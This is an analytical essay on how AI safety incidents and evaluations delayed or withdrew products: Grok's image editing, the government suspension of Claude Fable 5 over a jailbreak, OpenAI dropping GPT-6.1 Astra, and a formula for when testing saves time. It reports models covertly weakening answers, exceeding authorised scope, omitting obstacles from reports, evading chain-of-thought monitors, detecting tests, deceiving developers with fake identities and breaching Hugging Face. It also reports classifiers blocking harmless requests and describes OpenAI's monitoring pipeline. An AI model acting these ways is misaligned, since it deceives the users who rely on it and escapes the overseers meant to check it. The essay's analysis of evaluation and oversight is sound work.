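In late December 2025, X gave users an easy way to edit pictures with Grok, and many used it to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. X limited the feature to paying customers on 9 January 2026 and said a few days later that it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so on 11 January. Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days, and Indonesia lifted its block, with conditions, after about three weeks.

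Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed with its own two weeks later. The Commission wanted to know whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's new functions before releasing them in the EU, as the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. The Commission can fine a company that breaks this law up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

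A missing test may not have caused the second incident. xAI had already sold an image tool with a "spicy" mode for sexual content, so it had chosen to allow more than its competitors did. Even a careful evaluation might have changed little if the company was willing to accept the result.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

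Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that company staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. They were looking mainly for a universal jailbreak and did not find one, though UK AISI made some progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

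Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the last month, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past the classifiers would still reach nothing dangerous. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

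The first complaint after launch came from readers of the system card, who noticed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker answers to some questions about building advanced AI without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within about a day, the company apologised and agreed to make the limits visible. More testing would not have prevented this dispute, because Anthropic had designed the model to behave that way.

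At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order from the US Department of Commerce. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening but kept its other models on sale.

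*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account in an AI newsletter, calls this the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model. That is true of worldwide access, but in 2023 an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

### How serious the jailbreak was

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several security flaws in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

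Anthropic considered the finding minor. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which is everyday work for people who defend computer systems. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, three, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. The company argued that nobody could release a frontier model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall.

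The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. Anthropic had a stake in the result of its own comparison, but it named the models and most of them were available to others, so a false claim would have been easy to expose.

The government published no technical assessment to counter this, and its letter to Anthropic gave no details of the threat. The fullest public defence came from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks regarded the model as a cyberweapon and thought a jailbreak of it was serious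 almost by definition. A White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the Amazon researchers had obtained, which other models could also provide. Sacks worried about what someone might obtain next, since the same safeguards blocked access to Mythos 5's full hacking ability. One harmless result doesn't show that a jailbreak can't produce harmful ones. However, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government for two weeks and reported that the technique gave no access to abilities unique to Mythos.

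Officials may have had other reasons too. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic's reply that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. If that was the real reason, better testing could not have prevented the order, and Anthropic's only alternative was to launch later.

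The legal grounds were also unusual. Commerce relied on a 2018 law that lets it place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. A developer planning its release in May 2026 would have had little reason to expect a suspension on these grounds. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

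### How Fable 5 returned

Access came back in stages. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic put Fable 5 back on general sale the next day. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

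Anthropic fixed the problem with a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse and refused basic biology questions as well as coding tasks. Fable 5 was therefore slightly less useful when it returned than at launch, a loss that the number of days off the market doesn't measure.

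Fable 5 first went on sale on 9 June, but its lasting availability began 22 days later, on 1 July. It was off the market for 19 of those days. If Anthropic had learned of the jailbreak before the launch, trained the classifier and waited until 1 July to release the model, customers would have lost only three days of access.

This would probably not have been enough. Anthropic believes that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so testers would probably have found another narrow jailbreak soon after 1 July. The government could then have reacted in the same way. The company lacked an agreed rule for telling a minor jailbreak from one that justifies a suspension.

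Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first two. Such a scale would also make testing before release more useful, because a developer would know which results should delay a launch. The scale would help only if the government accepted it.

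### What the suspension cost Anthropic

Anthropic has not published a figure for lost sales. The prospectus for its share offering describes the suspension and warns that similar actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus also warns of "material revenue losses", but that warning concerns an earlier dispute. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of Defense declared the company a risk to its supply chain.

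Fortune (2026) reports that total revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $11.5 billion in the second, which included the first 18 days without Fable 5. Revenue might have grown even more without the suspension.

As a rough upper estimate, the suspension cost Anthropic about $190 million, less than 2% of its second-quarter revenue. In July, Fable 5 ranked third among Anthropic's models in spending by businesses that use Ramp, a provider of company cards, according to figures quoted by Willison. The second-ranked model's share was 8.3%, so Fable 5's was no higher. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $126 million a day in the second quarter, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. The estimate assumes that Fable 5 would have brought in 8% of this and that the company lost all of it.

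The true loss was probably smaller than the estimate, because many customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. But the estimate could also be too low, because Ramp's customers may not be typical and the weeks after a launch can be unusually busy.

Growth slowed in the next quarter, when revenue reached $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) offers several explanations in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, including strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, a possible summer lull and users' dislike of some Claude models. Another is that some customers object to a Fable 5 safeguard, under which Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. A safeguard can therefore reduce sales for as long as a model is on the market, whereas the suspension lasted 19 days.

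Investors could also have lost confidence. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared forecasts made before and during the suspension. Its central estimate of Anthropic's yearly revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The estimated chance that the company would go public by late May 2027 fell from 88% to 78%, and the low end of the range for its market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. The forecast mostly recovered once the government lifted the order, and Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

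Anthropic also made promises that may slow its later releases. It will give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, assign technical staff to help with the tests, and provide computing power for the government's own research. If these tests add even a week to each of several releases, the suspension could delay Anthropic's releases by more than the 19 days it lasted.

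### Lawsuits and lost contracts

A company can face lawsuits over weak testing even if it doesn't withdraw the product. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024 to beat an announcement by Google, and cut months of planned safety testing to one week. Seven more lawsuits, filed in California courts in November 2025, made similar claims about rushed testing.

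In its reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, saying that he had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The single week described in the newspaper reports covered only tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons. To prove that the hurry caused the harm, the families would have to show that more time would have allowed a test that found the problem. Longer weapons tests would not have found it, but a test of very long conversations might have, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on.

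OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026, 21 months after its launch, so the alleged rush did make the model lastingly available sooner. Any damages would be paid years after the release decision, possibly from a different budget, so managers can easily leave them out when they set a release date.

In 2025, the US government's purchasing agency reportedly dropped xAI from a planned agreement after Grok's posts about Hitler. That September, the agency signed an agreement that let government departments use Grok for 42 cents each. The posts seem to have delayed xAI's deal with this customer by about two months and lost it very little revenue from the agency.

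A company that tests carefully can still lose contracts. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense began when the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

### The European Commission's power to recall a model

The Commerce Department had to adapt export law to take Fable 5 off the market. In the European Union, the AI Act specifically empowers the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as stopping further supply, and recalling it as also disabling it for those who already have it, though the two have nearly the same effect for a hosted model.

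The Commission would usually proceed in steps. It can first evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It may then hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer to reduce the risk. If the Commission accepts the offer, it can make the commitment binding and close the matter. Otherwise it can request measures ranging from better safeguards to a recall. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

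The Act made these powers enforceable from 2 August 2026. They connect testing with withdrawal more directly than the American order did. Providers of the most capable models must by law evaluate them, including by simulated attacks, and record the results. A company that skips the evaluation breaks the law even if its model proves harmless, and it would have little evidence to offer in a dialogue with the Commission.

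A developer in Fable 5's position would probably fare better under this procedure, because it could keep selling the model while it fixed the fault and the talks continued. That is an advantage only if the fault is minor. If the jailbreak were dangerous, attackers could keep using it during the talks.

### What the record leaves out

The table lists the cases by launch date, with what the public knows about gaps in testing. It includes OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

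| Product | Known gap before release | Effect on availability |
|---|---|---|
| Galactica demo, 2022 | Unclear | Never returned |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Too little testing, by a founder's account | Off for 188 days |
| Microsoft Recall, 2024 | No public trial | Release postponed by 311 days |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No test for flattery; testers' doubts overridden | Update removed, older version stayed |
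| Grok's replies on X, July 2025 | Unclear | Text replies off for a few days |
| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | Under investigation by the EU from January 2026 | Restricted; blocked for 12 to 22 days in two countries |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | None known, apart from the narrow jailbreak | Off for 19 days |

Three of the seven cases have a well-documented gap. This cannot show how risky it is to leave a gap, because the list includes only releases that were withdrawn or restricted. If the seven came from 700 releases, and 300 of those had a similar gap, then 1% of releases would have been withdrawn or restricted both with a gap (3 of 300) and without one (4 of 400), so the gap would have made no difference. If only 30 of the 700 had a gap, the rates would be 10% (3 of 30) and 0.6% (4 of 670), so a gap would have made withdrawal or restriction about 17 times as likely.

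Nobody knows how often models released with little published testing run into trouble, but it is easy to find some that didn't. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and did not have to withdraw it. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, published one about six weeks later and kept the model on sale throughout. Reporters had little reason to return to such launches, but they wrote hundreds of articles about Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers.

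Hindsight adds to the problem. No developer tests everything, so after a failure people can nearly always name a test that would have caught it. The same developer may have skipped many other tests that would have found nothing. Before the launch, the test Google left out, one with historical prompts, would have looked no different from those.

The record may also miss faults that developers fixed quietly, harmful uses that never became public, and dangerous open-weights models, which nobody can withdraw. Small companies get less attention than Google or OpenAI and could withdraw a faulty product without anyone outside noticing.

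Even among famous products, withdrawals were mostly short or partial. Google stopped one function of Gemini, X restricted one function of Grok, and Anthropic's customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8. Only the Galactica demo was permanently withdrawn. After a bad release, a company with several products on sale has usually lost its newest feature for some weeks or months. The two longest interruptions, Gemini's and Recall's, both followed a check that the company could have made before announcing a release date.

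## Failures found before release and the delays they caused

A developer that tests a model thoroughly can also lose weeks if it finds a fault that it has to repair before release. In 2026 OpenAI delayed one flagship model, held back the next and stopped some of its training. A company that skips evaluation avoids such delays, at least at first.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, soon after GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had dropped the release.

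Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it reported its actions honestly. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli explains that staying within scope means doing only what the user has authorised, and that accurate reporting means telling the user what the model did, including anything it could not complete.

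The two faults are worse together. If a model oversteps its instructions, the user can try to undo the damage, but may not know about it if the model also hides what it did. The faults also make the main improvement less useful, since people can leave a model to work alone only if they can trust its reports.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra was not due until October, so customers got their upgrade between 17 and 47 days late, depending on the planned release date. In the meantime they could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, as Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

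News reports differ on whether OpenAI cancelled the model or only delayed it. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the company would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. If GPT-6.2 Astra came from that base, as seems likely, OpenAI did not have to repeat the pretraining. It lost a planned release and some weeks of post-training and testing.

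The dates in SecureBio's report show roughly how OpenAI used the 50 days. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, 28 days after OpenAI dropped the earlier model. It reported the weak refusals on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI therefore needed at most four weeks to produce a version that outsiders could test, and spent the last three weeks testing and adjusting it. OpenAI fixed the weak refusals in a week or less, and this may not have delayed the release, because it was still changing the model for other reasons. Some early reviewers disliked GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI thought they had missed last-minute improvements.

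Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra and repairing it afterwards could have taken longer than fixing it first. Suppose OpenAI had skipped the two evaluations, released the model on 15 October and rolled it back two weeks later. If the successor had still taken 50 days from then, it would have arrived on 18 December, a month later than it did. In exchange, customers would have had the faulty version for two weeks.

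But this assumes that the faults would have forced a rollback. Baronchelli points out that the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm. If OpenAI could have kept the model on sale until its successor was ready, holding it back did not get a lasting version to customers any sooner, and left them without a more capable model for several weeks.

### What GPT-6.2 Astra did and did not improve

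GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to the system card highlights reprinted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra had been worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within scope, so OpenAI seems to have fixed most of that problem.

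The honesty results were weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles, such as a missing file, when reporting on its work. By Baronchelli's definition, this is a failure of accurate reporting, one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, and it apparently considered the remaining ones minor enough to release the model.

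Some other results also got worse. OpenAI found that the new model resisted jailbreaks less well, and partly fixed this by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses. The model also showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. In some tests, it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads unchanged scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The day after OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, had told the Science Media Centre that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause. GPT-6.2 Astra's results can't show whether the cause remains, because a model that recognises more tests may pass them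 without behaving better elsewhere.

In those 50 days, OpenAI got roughly back to its September level of safety on the published tests, with a more capable model. The product was still unpolished. Early testers reported that the model fell into unproductive loops, gave confusing answers and declared tasks finished too soon, according to Keverenge.

### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra had also been late. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI moved work on the model into isolated environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of its weights. It also began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on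 1 September and released the model two days later.

OpenAI had not published a release date, so outsiders can't work out the exact delay. The delay began before the August warning. Fortune (2026) reported that a pause after the Hugging Face breach in July had already set Astra back by some weeks. On 1 September, OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release "over the past several weeks".

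On 3 September OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to give it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Only a small group of testers, including the US government, got access to its full hacking abilities. The general version refuses advanced security work such as writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

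The model that came out of this did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests.

| Test result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding security systems | 56% | 0% |
| Went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

In the first row, the share of forbidden requests the model failed to refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by almost four-fifths. The third row comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and may describe another version of the test in the second row. In both the second and third rows, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards, so customers would have seen fewer attempts than those rows report.

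OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a broader simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this drop could come from worse detection, because Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

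The delay probably explains only part of the improvement. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for Astra's better behaviour, from changes in pretraining to more careful grading during reinforcement learning. Much of this work must have started before August. The extra weeks seem to have gone mainly into security, monitoring and further tests of the safeguards.

OpenAI's zeros also did not hold in every other test. On 28 September, the day OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, UK AISI published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson quotes examples, including the model's use of fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but UK AISI still found the behaviour concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets it had described as real. An outside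 evaluator found this serious fault within a month of Astra's release, even though OpenAI had spent several weeks making the model safer.

### Training pauses after the Hugging Face breach

A safety failure can delay models that are far from release. When OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

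The largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold longer. On 18 August it was still paused while OpenAI tried out its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, at least four weeks after the breach, and was still holding back some small experimental runs four days later. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so the pause could have delayed GPT-6 Astra's successors, though it did not delay GPT-6 Astra itself.

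The breach delayed Astra, which had no part in it, because OpenAI had to secure research systems that several models used. This resembles the two-stage example, in which a fault caused extra delay when later work depended on it. A fault in shared research systems can stop many projects at once, including those whose own tests have gone well, whereas a fault in one finished model usually delays only that model.

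Some of the time during the pauses was still useful, because OpenAI could run smaller experiments and moved safety work into the new environments first. But a team that has to stop a project at short notice probably loses more than one that planned the same break.

The July breach happened during a safety evaluation, so testing has its own risks. To find out how well a model can hack, evaluators ask it to attack something and may turn off safeguards that would make it refuse. The version OpenAI tested was less protected than the version it sold, and the company believes that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the breach.

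Skipping the evaluation would have avoided this breach but left OpenAI without a measurement of what the models could do. A model that exceeds its permissions during a test may also do so during other work. Securing the test environment beforehand would have been the better way to save time, though it also takes engineering work. OpenAI has since promised to recommend security controls to outside groups that run higher-risk evaluations of Astra.

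In September, OpenAI again halted training of its latest models as reports of AI agents "going rogue" mounted, according to a Guardian report of 27 September that Jackson links to. Jackson attributes the halt to concerns similar to those that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The cost of monitoring

Before the breach, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and all tool use for Astra.

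The system uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. The detectors pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can read for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. If the larger systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the staff on duty. Staff are expected to stop the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

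OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, although the figure varies a lot between jobs. (Inference means running a model to produce text or actions, as opposed to adjusting it.) If a training run needed ten weeks of inference on a fixed number of chips, and the monitors shared those chips, the run would take 12 weeks. Monitoring would add two weeks to every such run, as long as the delay from the summer pause.

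The real delay is probably smaller, because the estimate leaves out the computing power that reinforcement learning spends on adjusting the model, and because a company can run the monitors on other chips, which adds expense instead of delay. But frontier developers are usually short of chips, so computing power used for monitors is not available for training or for customers. OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

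Unlike a pause, monitoring continues for as long as the company trains and sells such models. OpenAI hopes to make future models so well behaved that they never trigger the monitors, but even then it would have to keep the monitors running to know it had succeeded.

### Anthropic's postponed pretraining

Anthropic reportedly postponed a pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027, which Dario Amodei presents as a precaution. OpenAI stopped its training in the summer because something had already gone wrong.

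The two months can't be compared directly with the 50 days between OpenAI's two announcements. Pretraining comes at the start of a model's development, and a company can make up some of the time later, for example by using more chips. It can also keep improving and releasing models built on its current base. If the rest of the work has to wait for pretraining and the company makes up none of the time, customers will get the next generation about two months late.

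A planned postponement is less disruptive in one respect, because the company can move staff and chips to other work in advance. But it is harder for outsiders to judge. OpenAI's pauses followed a breach that another company could confirm, whereas a delay taken as a precaution would look much the same as one taken because the company was short of chips or not ready.

Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

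### Competitive cost and criticism

OpenAI presents its delays as time it needed to meet its own standards. When it released GPT-6 Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had needed extra time for safety and alignment but that users would find the model "worth the wait". Axios wrote that the August slowdown could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that by late September the wider industry was also under pressure to slow down.

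Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to drop GPT-6.1 Astra and deserves some credit, because the decision hurt the company. OpenAI made it just before DevDay, its event for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Rivals might take advantage of the delay, and companies that are behind have strong reasons to ignore safety concerns and release quickly.

The competitive harm to OpenAI is hard to measure. GPT-6 Astra never led Artificial Analysis's general index, so OpenAI did not lose first place there by dropping Astra's successor, though it may have missed a chance to take it. Users who say they will switch may not, and those who do may return when the next model appears.

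Jackson also considers the suspicion that OpenAI announced the decision for publicity, since talk of dangerous models has sometimes made AI companies look more powerful. But investors had begun to react badly to safety worries, so the announcement was a risky way to attract them, and many people who work on AI believe the dangers are real.

Jackson objects mainly that OpenAI made the decision alone. The company had repeatedly failed to contain its models, and when its agents got into Australian government medical data, it apparently did not tell officials for weeks. Barez also wants independent oversight of such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI in health at the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that AI companies were talking more about slowing down but changing less, and called for enforceable rules from governments. Baronchelli found it odd that anyone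 debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

A common rule could reduce the competitive disadvantage of a delay, though it would not make repairs faster. If every developer had to hold back a model that did worse than its predecessor at staying within scope, a company that found this fault would fall less far behind rivals that had not looked for it. At present, a developer that tests carefully may lose customers to one that tests less, at least until the less-tested model fails in public.

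The known delays are probably not typical. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra so close to its planned release that the change became news. A developer that finds a fault before outsiders know of any release date can take three more weeks to fix it without the public noticing. Outsiders are therefore more likely to hear about long delays and late discoveries than about tests that found a fault early and caused little delay.

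## A calculation of when evaluation saves more time than it takes

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI's upgrade by up to 47 days, while Google lost about six months after releasing Gemini's feature for generating images of people with too little testing. A developer deciding whether to evaluate a model doesn't know which kind of delay it faces, so it has to weight the length of each by its probability. The simple calculation below does this, but it is not a published result and nobody has fitted it to data.

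### The break-even condition

The model uses six quantities, with all times in weeks:

- *e*: the time evaluation adds to the schedule
- *p*: the chance that the product has a serious fault
- *s*: the chance that evaluation finds the fault, if there is one
- *f*: the time it takes to fix the fault before release
- *q*: the chance that a fault left in the product forces a withdrawal
- *F*: the time then lost, from the first release until the product is back on sale for good

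A developer that evaluates always loses *e* weeks. With probability *ps*, the product has a fault and evaluation finds it, which takes another *f* weeks to fix. With probability *p*(1 − *s*), the product has a fault that evaluation misses, and the developer then loses *qF* weeks on average. The expected delay is therefore

*e* + *psf* + *p*(1 − *s*)*qF*.

Without evaluation, every fault stays in the product, and the expected delay is *pqF*. Subtracting one from the other shows that evaluation saves time only if

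*ps*(*qF* − *f*) > *e*.

Here *ps* is the chance that evaluation catches a fault, and *qF* − *f* is the average time saved by each catch.

The two-stage example is a special case in which every outcome is certain (*p* = *s* = *q* = 1). The test took 5 days and the early repairs took 20. Without the test, the product was on sale for 30 days and then off the market for 40, so *F* was 70. The formula gives a saving of 70 − 20 − 5 = 45 days, as before.

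### Two invented cases

The table applies the formula to a hardware product, which the maker must recall if it is faulty, and a hosted AI model, which the developer can roll back. All the inputs are invented.

| | Hardware product | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Time evaluation adds (*e*) | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Chance of a serious fault (*p*) | 60% | 30% |
| Chance that evaluation finds it (*s*) | 80% | 50% |
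| Time to fix it before release (*f*) | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Chance that it forces a withdrawal (*q*) | 90% | 30% |
| Time lost to a withdrawal (*F*) | 30 weeks | 1 week |
| Expected delay with evaluation | 9.2 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| Expected delay without evaluation | 16.2 weeks | 0.1 weeks |

Evaluation saves the hardware maker about 7 weeks. It would still save time if it took 10 weeks instead of 4, or if the chance of a serious fault were only 25%.

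Evaluation delays the hosted model by about 2.4 weeks. For evaluation to save time instead, *F* would have to exceed about 54 weeks, which is longer than any of the temporary withdrawals described earlier. If every serious fault forced a withdrawal (*q* = 1), the threshold would fall to about 16 weeks. Gemini's images of people took well over that long, beginning to return about 30 weeks after their launch, but Claude Fable 5 was back on sale for good after about 3 weeks.

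For Gemini, evaluation would not have saved more time than it took if the repair had needed 26 weeks even before launch, because each problem caught would then have saved only 4 weeks. But Google spent some of the 30 weeks on work it could have done before launch. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back. In August, Google's *New in Gemini* reported better evaluation sets and more red teaming. *F* can therefore include time spent on testing that was skipped before launch.

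*q* and *F* affect the result only through their product, so a 10% chance of losing 30 weeks counts the same as a certain loss of 3 weeks. A large company with many products may be content to treat the two as equal. A start-up with one product might not survive 30 weeks without sales, so it should give the long delay more weight than the formula does.

### When a perfect test still causes delay

For the hosted model, even a test that took no time and found every fault would delay the release by 0.8 weeks on average. If 30 of 100 such models have a serious fault, the perfect test finds all 30, and the developers spend 3 weeks fixing each one, or 90 weeks in total. Without the test, only 9 of the 30 faults force a withdrawal, and each withdrawal loses a week, or 9 weeks in total.

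This happens whenever *qF* is less than *f*. The test reveals faults that customers and regulators would have tolerated, and the developer repairs them anyway. In that case, the more likely the model is to be faulty, the more time the developer loses by evaluating it. If *p* doubled to 60%, the ordinary two-week evaluation would delay the developer by 2.8 weeks instead of 2.4.

The formula assumes that the developer repairs every fault it finds, and these repairs cause the delay. A developer that cared only about speed could run the perfect test, ignore the result and release on the same day. But without the repairs, 21 of the 100 models would stay on sale with a serious fault. Most of the benefit of the repairs goes to users and outsiders, while the developer bears the delay.

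A developer that expects to be forced to act on bad results may therefore prefer not to look for them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) found a similar effect in a model of companies that are not liable for harm. These companies investigate a product's risks less when the law makes them disclose what they know than when they may keep bad news to themselves. A rule that developers must fix every fault they find could likewise reduce testing, unless the law also requires the tests, as the EU's AI Act does for the most capable models.

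### How regulation, liability and parallel testing change the result

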